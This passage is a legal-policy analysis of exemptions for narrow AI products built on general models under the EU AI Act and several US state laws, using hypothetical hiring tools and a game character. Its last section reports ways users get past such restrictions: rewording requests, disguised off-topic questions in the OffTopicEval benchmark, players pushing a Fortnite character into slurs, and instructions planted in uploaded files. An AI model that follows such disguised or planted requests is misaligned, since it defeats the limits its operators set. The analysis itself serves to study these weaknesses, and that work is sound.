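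This reply seems right about the wording, but it doesn't address the safety concern. ESM3, like COMPAS, suggests that a narrow model can still cause serious harm, so generality is a poor condition for rules about weapons. Of the remedies that Qureshi and colleagues discuss, the amendment separating systemic risk from generality fits the problem best, though they expect it to take a long time. Broadening the meaning of "general" would be quicker, but it would make it harder to predict whether the definition covers any other specialist model.

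### Frontier models in California and New York

California and New York start from a similar idea of a general model but regulate only the largest. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's original bill also required compute costs above $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition of the models it covers. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

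Unlike Article 3(63), this definition refers to what the developer designed the model for. A developer could argue that a very large model was never meant to be general. The maker of a wrapper can't use that argument, because the wrapper's narrow purpose doesn't change what the developer designed the model for.

| | Which models | Compute line | The 8-billion-parameter example (7.2 × 10²³) |
|---|---|---|---|
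| EU: general-purpose | Capable of a wide range of distinct tasks | 10²³, indicative, plus an output condition | About 7 times above |
| EU: systemic risk | General-purpose, with capabilities like those of the most advanced models | 10²⁵, a presumption the provider can rebut | About 14 times below |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Foundation models | 10²⁶, part of the definition | About 140 times below |

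Both states also limit who has duties. *California's SB 53*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the California law applies to developers who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. New York uses the same revenue threshold. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, even if they reach the model through a programming interface. The maker of Build A or B would therefore have no duties under the New York law even if it rented the most powerful model on the market, and Build C's 8-billion-parameter model is too small for either law to cover.

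## Exemptions based on intended purpose in the EU AI Act

EU duties for general models fall mostly on whoever trained the model, so a rule about hiring has to apply to the job-application sorter as a product. The AI Act classifies products by their intended purpose, as the provider's documents describe it. The definition, in Article 3(12), includes the context and conditions of use but doesn't mention what the underlying model could do.

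A system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if that product (a lift, for example) needs an outside safety assessment. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 4(a) of that list covers systems that providers intend for recruiting or selecting people, so the job-application sorter falls under Annex III.

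The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed account of how this works. They were due on 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission took comments until 23 July and had not published a final version by early December. It has said it will adopt one by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's compliance guide *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. The final guidelines won't be binding, but in *AI Act Update*, Skadden lawyers Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect them to influence how regulators classify systems.

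### The four conditions in Article 6(3)

A provider whose system has a listed use can still exempt it under Article 6(3) if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed. It may flag errors in a finished assessment, but it may not produce a substantially different one (paragraph 96).
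- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when a school checks a teacher's grading for inconsistencies. It must not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing, searching or linking files.

The European Commission explains in paragraph 88 that meeting one condition is enough for a system to be exempt, "despite the fact that certain risks might remain". The conditions replace a separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. Because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, the Commission wants authorities to interpret them narrowly and apply them only to systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*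 (2026) that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

A provider can't exempt a system just by requiring a person to approve its output. The Commission explains in paragraphs 70 and 71 that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. Human involvement can only help show that the system performs a procedural or preparatory task, or that it only improves finished work.

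### Sorting, scoring and profiling

For the job-application tool, the most important distinction is between sorting and evaluating. In paragraphs 91 to 93, the European Commission accepts a tool that sorts school applications by the grade applied for, using information in the application and without assessing whether the child is suitable. It also accepts one that files visa documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary". The visa tool would lose the exemption if it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", hid some of them or suggested next steps. Scoring or ranking influences the later assessment too much to count as a narrow procedural task.

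Under paragraph 108, a preparatory tool may supply only general information, such as references to the relevant law, and not a recommendation or evaluation in a specific case. A ranking therefore does not qualify as preparation for the recruiter's own decision, even if the provider presents it that way.

The word "sorting" doesn't determine whether a tool is high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the Act gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk use. That example is consistent with the draft if it refers to software that sorts candidates by merit, or if it describes how the software is classified before a provider claims the exemption.

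Profiling removes the exemption even if the system meets one of the four conditions. In paragraph 112 the Commission explains that profiling must include some prediction, assessment or judgement about a person, so grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count. It gives the example of a hiring tool that looks for departures from a firm's past recruitment decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. That tool might meet the condition on decision patterns, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

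This creates a difficulty for even the simplest version of the sorter. If someone applies for an advertised accounting job and Build A files the application under finance, the tool has used a fact in the application, much like the school tool. But if someone applies without naming a vacancy, the model has to infer from their work history whether they would fit in finance or operations. The Commission's description of profiling includes evaluating people's characteristics to place them in a group, in particular to predict their ability to perform a task. Sorting applications into the same five labels could therefore be exempt for one kind of application and high-risk for the other. The provider could avoid the problem by sending every application without a named vacancy to "other".

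### Broad marketing and split designs

A provider could try to exploit the test by marketing a tool for general use and excluding hiring in the small print. The European Commission addresses this in paragraph 12. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, authorities will treat its intended purpose as including the high-risk ones. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's capabilities. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

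A provider could also try to avoid the test by dividing a high-risk task among several modest tools. It might sell one module that copies years of experience from each CV into a table, another that converts the figures into points, and a third that sorts the table. The European Commission judges such a design as a whole (paragraph 75). If the combined purpose or output materially influences decisions about individuals, none of the modules is exempt. A procedural function remains eligible for exemption if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into such outputs (paragraph 76).

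The same rule applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions, but the draft isn't quite consistent about them. Under paragraph 75, the linked actions must together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Paragraph 90 can be read as denying the exemption to any tool that is part of an agentic system. On that reading, Build A would become high-risk if an employer's scheduling agent used its labels to decide which department's calendar to open. Paragraph 75's wording fits the purpose of the exemption better.

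### Self-assessment, registration and correction

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Under paragraphs 113 to 116 of the draft, it must write an assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment must state the system's intended purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition for exemption it meets and why, and why it doesn't profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to any authority that asks for it. The European Commission encourages employers and other deployers to check the database before they buy.

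These duties apply only to a provider that accepts that its system has a listed use and then claims an exemption. A provider that concludes its system has no listed use doesn't have to register anything. The maker of Build A might argue that filing post by department is office administration, not recruitment. That argument looks weak because Annex III describes recruitment broadly, but if a provider relied on it, authorities would have no entry to find.

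*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps the duty to register but shortens the form. The provider no longer has to summarize why it considers the system not to be high-risk or list the member states where the system is available, but it must still name the condition it relies on. An employer or journalist who looks up the job-application sorter will therefore learn that its provider says it performs a narrow procedural task, but will need an authority's help to find out the provider's reasons.

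Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority can evaluate a system that its provider has exempted, require the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and order corrective action. It can also fine a provider who misclassified the system to avoid those requirements (paragraph 117). An honest mistake should lead to correction but not that fine, so the written assessment also serves as evidence of good faith. The authority is normally national, but under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility if the same company or group of companies makes both the general model and the hiring tool. An independent software firm that rents its model would deal with the national authority, even if its tool were identical.

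### How the builds come out

In the following table, all three builds have the same brochure, which advertises only filing by department.

| Product | Likely class under the draft | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Build A: fixed labels | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task | Inferring from a CV which work suits the applicant |
| Build B: chat window | Exempt, if all the provider's materials keep to filing | Selling it as a general recruitment assistant, or showing a ranking in a demonstration |
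| Build C: weights on the employer's machines | Exempt, for the same reason as Build A | The same inference from a CV |
| Build B, when a recruiter asks it to rank candidates | Probably still exempt for the provider; the employer may have become the provider of a high-risk system | Evidence that the provider invites or expects such requests |

Build C gets the same result as Build A because the weights have no bearing on intended purpose. Build B is less certain. Its maker sells recruiters a text box that accepts any question about an applicant, and an authority could argue that this presents the system as broadly applicable. Paragraph 12 supports the opposite view, because there the European Commission considers capabilities and foreseeable uses after the provider has presented the system as broadly applicable, to confirm that its purpose includes high-risk uses. If the brochure, instructions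 and examples all describe only filing, the draft gives an authority little basis for finding a broader purpose. The system prompt, which tells the model to decline other requests, would also support the provider's account, even if the model does not follow it.

### Abilities that no document mentions

An authority applying this test will mostly examine documents, examples and marketing. If the marketing is broad, it will also consider what users could foreseeably do with the product. It has no such reason to examine an ability the provider never mentions when the marketing is consistently narrow. So the fourth premise of the argument against narrow exemptions, that the legal test doesn't cover latent abilities, is largely correct here, although it was wrong about how the Act classifies models.

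If the provider's materials exclude ranking, the request from the recruiter in the last row of the table is what the Act calls a "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The European Commission describes this in paragraph 10 as, by definition, a use outside the intended purpose. Providers of high-risk systems have to take such misuse into account when they manage risks. But a provider with a valid exemption has none of the high-risk duties, so it doesn't have to consider whether recruiters will ask for rankings. It also doesn't have to build in logging, so there may be no record of those requests.

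The Act's profiling rule refers to a system that "performs" profiling, which suggests a test based on what the system does rather than its intended purpose. When Build B ranks ten applicants by merit, it evaluates personal data about their work, so on the plain wording the exemption should fail. In paragraph 111, however, the European Commission tells providers to determine whether the system "is intended to be used" to evaluate people. The one part of the exemption that could reflect actual use therefore depends mainly on the provider's plans. The Commission has a practical reason for this approach, since providers must classify a system before anyone has used it, and a single request from one customer would otherwise change the classification for all of them.

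The 2026 regulation also contains a ban that doesn't depend only on a system's intended purpose. It prohibits AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that providers intend for such material. It also covers other systems if their design, training, capabilities or functions make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. An authority enforcing the ban could therefore test the product. If the hiring rules had the same wording, a brochure describing Build B as a filing tool would not be enough to exempt it if a tester could reliably get rankings out of it.

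The regulation also changes the route for regulated products. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The hiring exemption has no comparable rule based on consequences. Misuse of a filing tool is less serious than a danger to health and safety, so legislators may reasonably have thought it didn't justify one.

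### When a user changes the purpose

Article 25 is the Act's main provision for cases where a customer uses an exempt product for something else. A deployer, distributor or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it makes a system high-risk by changing the system's intended purpose. The provision expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer that turned Build B into a ranking tool would therefore need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements).

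This works well when the change of purpose is a planned project. Suppose the employer writes its own system prompt for ranking applicants, connects the tool to its applicant database and tells its recruiters to use the scores. It has then made design decisions, has documents that describe the new purpose, and can carry out an assessment before starting.

With Build B, the change may consist of a recruiter typing "Which of these ten applicants looks strongest?" The employer hasn't altered the software, and the recruiter may have broken company policy by asking. It isn't clear that this modifies the intended purpose, because Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies in its documents, and the recruiter hasn't changed those. If the request is only misuse, the original provider keeps its exemption, the employer doesn't become a provider, and nobody has the high-risk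 duties for a ranking that may decide who gets an interview. If it does modify the purpose, the employer became the provider of a high-risk system when the recruiter typed the question, with duties it should have met beforehand.

Under a reading between these two, the test would be whether the employer has adopted ranking as a practice. A saved prompt, a written instruction to staff or months of tolerated use would count, but one recruiter's experiment would not. This test fits the idea of purpose better than either extreme, and it depends on something the employer can control. But it requires evidence of what people typed, which the authority may not have. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and will have to specify which uses count.

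An employer that does become the provider needs information about a system it didn't build. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, which strengthened the employer's position, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine an original provider that doesn't comply. But these duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of Build B will probably say so in its terms. That statement alone wouldn't keep a broadly marketed product from being classified as high-risk, but it would free the maker from having to help a customer who starts ranking people.

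### The postponement

No authority has yet had to apply these rules to a hiring tool. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. An EU regulation dated 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It did not change the four conditions in Article 6(3) or the profiling rule.

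The official reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026. The guidelines were also late, which IAPP describes as a key reason the regulation moved so quickly, after more than 110 EU-based businesses and other stakeholders had lobbied for a two-year pause.

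Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas the argument against narrow exemptions is that too few systems may count as high-risk. Both problems remain because the changes mostly affect when the duties start and how much paperwork they involve.

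The new dates matter more than an ordinary delay would, because of a grace period in Article 111(2). A system already on the market before the high-risk rules start will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly. Under the amended text, the cut-off moves with the postponed start date, so for hiring tools it is 2 December 2027. According to recital 39, one unit lawfully sold before the cut-off is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. In November 2027, a firm could therefore launch a tool that openly ranks applicants and keep selling it to private employers without the high-risk duties, as long as its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

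For products built on rented models, it may be hard to tell whether the design has stayed the same. The maker of Build B can leave its prompt and interface unchanged for years while its supplier replaces the underlying model with a more capable one. If that counts as a significant change, the supplier's update could end the grace period. If it doesn't, a tool that entered the market with a 2027 model could stay exempt while running on a much more capable successor.

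## Exemptions in US state law for bots that do only one thing

The EU's hiring exemption depends mostly on what a provider writes about its product. Several US states that recently regulated chatbots for companionship word their exemptions differently. Some exempt a bot "used only for" certain work, and others exempt one that "cannot" discuss certain topics. Neither phrase refers to the provider's plans, so both might seem better suited than the EU's wording to a product that can do more than its label says.

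### What California exempts

The best-known of these laws is California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including by referring users to crisis services. They have further duties to users they know are minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

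This definition is a capability test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) describes the California model as applying "regardless of how marketed", and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a bot's purpose isn't the determining factor unless an exemption applies. Most general models behind a chat window can keep up a friendly conversation. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* therefore warns that the law may cover ordinary website assistants, so a lot depends on its three exemptions:

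- **Business bots.** The bot is "used only for" customer service, technical assistance, internal research, a business's operational purposes, or productivity and analysis related to source information.
- **Video-game bots.** The bot must be a feature of a game, and it may reply only about that game. It "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct", and it cannot "maintain a dialogue on other topics unrelated to the video game".
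- **Voice assistants.** The product is a stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker, takes voice commands and acts as a voice-activated assistant. It "does not" sustain a relationship across interactions or generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses.

An earlier version of the bill exempted only customer-service bots, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A later California Legislature analysis lists the exemptions for games and smart speakers among changes that reduced the bill's support.

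### "Used only for"

The first exemption doesn't specify whose use counts. Suppose a shop runs an assistant for returns and refunds, and one customer comes back every night to talk about a divorce. The bot is still exempt if only the operator's use counts, because the shop uses it only for customer service. But if the customer's use counts, the bot has lost its exemption because of conversations the shop may learn about only from its logs.

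The word "only" favours the second reading, but that reading would make the exemption very easy to lose. The first reading is close to a test of intended purpose, though it still considers how the operator runs the bot. A shop that noticed the nightly visits and adjusted the assistant to encourage them would no longer be using it only for customer service, whatever the shop promised on its website. Counting uses that the operator knows about and tolerates would be a reasonable compromise, much like counting an employer's settled practice under the EU Act.

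Build B, the chat window for sorting job applications, would probably be exempt from California's SB 243 as a bot used for a business's operational purposes. It would stay exempt even if recruiters asked it to rank applicants, because ranking is an operational purpose too. SB 243 addresses emotional dependence and self-harm, not unfair hiring, so this exemption isn't a flaw in the law.

Two later laws are more specific than California's. Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, compares all three in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's HB 2225 exempts a customer-service bot only if it does not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and generate outputs likely to elicit emotional responses, so an operator there has to consider how the bot behaves as well as what it is for. Oregon's SB 1546 exempts software that "operates solely for" customer service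 and similar purposes, "regardless of the software's capability" to take in and produce natural language, so fluent conversation alone does not disqualify a business bot.

### Two readings of "cannot discuss"

The video-game exemption depends on what the bot, rather than its underlying model, is unable to discuss. The statute defines a companion chatbot as a system, so a bot with a filter that reliably blocked a topic would count as unable to discuss it, even if the model could do so at length. A bot restricted only by a system prompt is a harder case.

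Suppose an innkeeper in a game runs on a general model. The publisher's system prompt tells the model to talk only about the game world and to avoid mental health, self-harm and sex. A player types that they have felt hopeless since losing their job. The innkeeper steers the conversation back to a missing horse, but starts discussing depression after the player rewords the message twice.

On a strict reading, the innkeeper was never exempt, because it could discuss the topic and had only been told not to. The ordinary meaning of "cannot" supports this reading. So does the contrast with "does not" in the voice-assistant exemption, since courts often presume that legislators who change their wording within a provision mean something different. *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, 2026) concludes that the same word in a Connecticut law suggests technical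 guardrails, not merely content policies. A system prompt is hard to classify as either, because it is part of the software but works by instructing the model.

Irvin and colleagues' main example is a Darth Vader character that Epic Games put into Fortnite, using Google's Gemini model and voice software from ElevenLabs. Almost immediately after launch, players got it to produce profanity, insults and racial slurs. None of these is on the list of forbidden topics, but Irvin and colleagues argue that the same techniques could steer a character towards mental health or sex. If a court asked whether any player could ever steer a character to those topics, hardly any character whose lines come from a general model would qualify for the exemption.

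Under the strict reading, older game characters that offer a menu of scripted lines easily satisfy "cannot", but they hardly need an exemption because they don't hold the adaptive conversations that the law covers. An exemption that helped only them would do almost nothing, and courts try to avoid interpretations with that effect. A publisher could take a middle course by letting players speak freely and having the model choose each reply from several thousand lines that its writers had approved. That would be the game equivalent of Build A, which can only return one of five labels.

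On the lenient reading, "cannot" describes the bot as the publisher has configured it for ordinary play. The innkeeper qualifies, and so would many other characters on general models. But a publisher could then get the exemption by adding a sentence to a prompt. If a player got past that instruction and into the kind of conversation that worried the legislators, the publisher would have no duty under SB 243 to maintain a crisis protocol.

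The strict reading fits the text better, but it needs a limit because SB 243 doesn't specify who has to fail to get the bot talking or how hard they may try. Courts could reasonably ask whether players using the game's own interface could do it with modest effort, which a publisher could test before release. Under that test, the innkeeper would lose the exemption because it gave way after two rewordings, but a character that only a specialist could break after a week's work would keep it.

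### Problems with the wording

The topic list applies even when a listed topic is part of the game. Irvin and colleagues point out that a game about grief might have a companion who talks about loss and emotional pain. That character would lose the exemption despite staying within the game's subject. The condition therefore targets abilities connected to the harm, as it should under the argument against narrow exemptions, but it does so regardless of context.

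It could also discourage a sensible precaution. If the innkeeper gives the player a suicide hotline number, it has arguably discussed self-harm. The problem is worse in Oregon, where the game exemption requires that the software "does not respond to input on topics such as mental health", so even a polite refusal might count as a response. A court would probably avoid that result, but a cautious publisher might not want to rely on that.

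Irvin and colleagues also raise the possibility that regulators could refuse to treat a character as a "feature" of a game if it runs on another company's model. This seems the weakest of their concerns. The text requires the bot to be a feature of the game and doesn't mention who built the model. If using an outside model disqualified a bot, the exemption would depend on the publisher's supply contracts, which have little to do with the risk to players.

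### How other states word the exemption

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which takes effect in phases from 1 October 2026, closely follows California's law but numbers the conditions for the video-game exemption, which makes clear that a game bot must meet all of them. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Oregon's and Washington's laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, let individuals sue, as California's does. New York and Nebraska have no video-game exemption, according to Irvin and colleagues.

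While Colorado's chatbot bill was under discussion, legislators shifted its exemption for narrow bots from what a program is designed to do towards what it is able to do. As introduced in February 2026, the bill exempted a program "designed to provide outputs relating to a narrow and discrete topic" (Colorado General Assembly (2026)). A later version from the General Assembly added that the program "cannot generate" sexually explicit outputs. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, summarises the exemption as covering narrow-topic systems "unable to generate sexual or self-harm content". The governor signed the act on 29 May, and its duties start on 1 January 2027 (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026)).

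"Generate" may be stricter than "discuss". If a model writes a forbidden passage and a filter deletes it before the user sees it, the system hasn't discussed the topic with anyone, but it has arguably generated the passage.

The table shows how the innkeeper would fare if it met each law's general definition of a covered chatbot.

| Law | Key wording for game or narrow-topic bots | The innkeeper with only a system prompt |
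|---|---|---|
| California, Washington, Connecticut | "cannot discuss" | Exempt only on the lenient reading |
| Oregon | "does not respond to input" | Exempt, if at all, only until it responds on a listed topic |
| Colorado, as introduced | "designed to provide outputs" on a narrow topic | Probably exempt |
| Colorado, later version | the same, and "cannot generate" sexual content | Exempt only on a lenient reading of "cannot" |
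| New York, Nebraska | no game exemption | Covered |

### Colorado's 2024 AI Act and its replacement

Colorado also had exemptions much closer to the EU's. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. It exempted any system "intended to" perform a narrow procedural task, and certain systems intended to detect patterns in past decisions. Neither exemption depended on how customers used the system. Read literally, the first would have covered a tool intended to label and file job applications, even if an employer rejected people because of its labels.

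The act also listed eighteen types of everyday technology, including calculators, spreadsheets, AI-enabled video games and some informational chatbots. These were exempt unless, when deployed, they made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision. But a technology that did neither was already outside the definition of high-risk, so the list offered reassurance without changing what the law covered.

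The AI company xAI challenged the act in court, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. On 27 April 2026 a federal court suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI and the state attorney general, the National Law Review reports. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Employers and other deployers must tell people when automated technology materially influences such a decision, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Most of the old exemptions survive in some form, but several have new conditions:

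| Exemption in 2024 | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Systems intended for a narrow procedural task | Kept, but the task must not generate a prediction or inference about a person, or materially influence a decision |
| Systems intended to detect decision patterns | Dropped |
| Spreadsheets | Kept only if they need human analysis and use no machine learning, foundation models or large language models |
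| Calculators, databases, spell-checkers | Kept, without the condition about consequential decisions |
| Informational chatbots with a policy against harmful content | Kept if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a use policy forbids it |
| AI-enabled video games | Dropped from the list |

The spreadsheet rule is unusual because it depends on the technology inside the product. A spreadsheet with a language model loses its exemption even if the model only tidies column headings, while a spell-checker that runs on the same model stays exempt. Losing the exemption has limited consequences because the duties still apply only if the output materially influences a decision about someone.

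For the job-application sorter, the change from intention to effect matters more. Build A may lose the narrow-task exemption if it infers from an applicant's work history which department would suit them. It could still qualify under a separate provision for "administrative routing" if the label doesn't materially influence who gets selected.

If a recruiter asks Build B for a ranking and the employer uses it to choose whom to interview, the employer has the new duties regardless of how the brochure describes the tool. The tool's maker has documentation duties only if it marketed, configured or contracted the tool for such decisions. Under the act's provision on discrimination suits, the maker also isn't liable for uses it didn't intend. Colorado therefore applies a test of use to the employer and something close to a test of purpose to the maker. This avoids the gap in the EU Act, where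 one recruiter's request might leave nobody responsible, but it gives the maker little reason to make ranking difficult. Colorado's approach also depends on the employer finding out what its recruiters typed.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published on 11 August 2026, address products built on other companies' models. A firm that builds such an application for consequential decisions would have to obtain, as far as possible, whatever documentation the model's developer has prepared under the act and pass it on to customers. That documentation may not exist, because the act doesn't treat a component's maker as a developer if someone else built the component into a covered product without the maker's actual knowledge.

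### Guidance and court cases

The attorney general's office has also asked for comments on two possible standards for when technology "materially influences" a decision, according to Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots*. The standard will largely determine how much the narrow-task exemption covers. The office must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, but the act permits, and does not require, it to define "materially influences" further.

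The legal commentaries cited on these state laws report no enforcement action, attorney general's guidance or lawsuit that depended on one of the exemptions. xAI's case centred on the 2024 act's duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the replacement act removed. Many people have sued over chatbots under wiretapping laws, but JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation* explains that those suits use a different legal theory. In August 2026, Irvin and colleagues expected courts in different states to rule differently on the video-game exemptions.

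## Whether prompts, filters and tools keep a general model to one task

A game character that "cannot discuss" self-harm and a hiring tool that never ranks anyone both rely on their wrappers for these limits, because the general models inside them could discuss self-harm or rank applicants. How well a wrapper restricts the model has to be tested by experiment. The third premise of the argument against narrow exemptions, that somebody can reach the model's other abilities with little effort, depends largely on the results. The results vary with the kind of restriction and with who is trying to get past it.

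### Five ways to restrict a model

A system prompt is the weakest restriction. The provider of Build B, the chat window for sorting job applications, uses one to instruct the model to decline everything except filing. The model's developer has trained it to prioritize the provider's instructions, so it is likely, but not certain, to comply. A recruiter who finds the right wording may therefore get any text the model can produce.

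A topic filter is separate software, often a second model, that reads each request or answer and blocks those outside the permitted subject. It adds a second obstacle for the recruiter. But "Which of these ten applicants looks strongest?" is about recruitment, so a filter that blocks by subject would let it through. The provider needs a filter that can make the much finer distinction between filing and evaluating. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) investigates a different kind of filter, which uses signals inside the model to detect requests outside its permitted domain. A firm that rents its model usually has no access to those signals, so it would need the model's developer to supply such a filter.

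With a fixed output format, the recruiter's wording matters much less. Build A can return only one of five department labels, whatever the model would otherwise have written. A recruiter could still extract a little information with each upload by planting an instruction in the file, if the model followed it. Ten applicants can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and nine uploads, each returning one of five labels, can distinguish only 5⁹ of them, or about two million. A full ranking would take at least ten uploads, but two could be enough to identify the strongest applicant. The format makes ranking awkward but still possible, and the attempt would leave odd files on the provider's server.

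Removing tools limits the actions a product can take more than the text it can write. Without access to email or the applicant database, neither build can send rejections, however someone words the request. But Build B can still rank ten CVs that a recruiter has pasted in, because it needs no tools to do so.

If a product does need tools, its provider can have ordinary software check each action before it happens. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Guardian Agent Bench* with six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, on 580 workplace scenarios. Their software compared each proposed use of a tool with a set of rules, then allowed it, blocked it or returned it with a correction. All six models scored 2.8 to 7.7 points higher with these checks than with a system prompt containing safety instructions. The benchmark measures whether agents use the right tools correctly,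 so the result supports enforcing limits outside the model in general but doesn't show how often an agent would leave its task.

The last restriction, running the product only on the maker's server, protects the other four. Recruiters and the employer's technical staff can't delete a system prompt or switch off a filter they can't access. Build C lacks this protection. Staff who have the weights can load the model into other software and ask it anything, so only fine-tuning still limits them. Hosting doesn't restrict the provider, and it doesn't help Build B much if a recruiter can get a ranking through the ordinary chat window.

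### How OffTopicEval tests a system prompt

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well a system prompt works alone. They built 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank helper, a medical appointment scheduler and an HR helper, by giving a general model a thorough system prompt for each role. Each prompt described the agent's job and which requests to accept or refuse, and included rules for resisting manipulation, a stock reply to off-topic questions and some examples.

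The off-topic questions were 3,351 factual exam questions in each of three languages (English, Chinese and Hindi), on subjects from algebra to virology. Lei and colleagues also prepared disguised versions for each agent, 211,113 in total, which asked for the same information. Each agent also received 50 legitimate questions per language, to check that it didn't simply refuse everything. They tested 20 open-weight models this way, and six closed models in English only.

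The benchmark combines the results into one score. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accepted 99.32 percent of the legitimate English questions. It refused 80.42 percent of the plain off-topic questions and 35.82 percent of the disguised ones. The mean of the two refusal rates is:

(80.42 + 35.82) / 2 = 58.12

The score is the harmonic mean of this number and the acceptance rate:

2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

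A harmonic mean is closer to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't score well by accepting everything or refusing everything. But the score can make a restriction look firmer than it is. GPT-OSS 120B scored 73 but failed to refuse almost two thirds of the disguised questions.

The table gives English results for some of the models, in percent except for the score.

| Model | Accepted legitimate questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions | Score |
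|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (closed) | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
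| Claude Opus 4.1 (closed) | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

In the main comparison by Lei and colleagues, twelve open-weight models failed to refuse an average of 30 percent of plain off-topic questions and 74 percent of disguised ones. The paper's introduction instead gives averages of 12.24 and 70.72 percent, but the detailed results show that the first figure covers only three large open-weight models. The second is the number of percentage points by which those three models' refusal rate fell between plain and disguised questions. They failed to refuse about 83 percent of the disguised questions.

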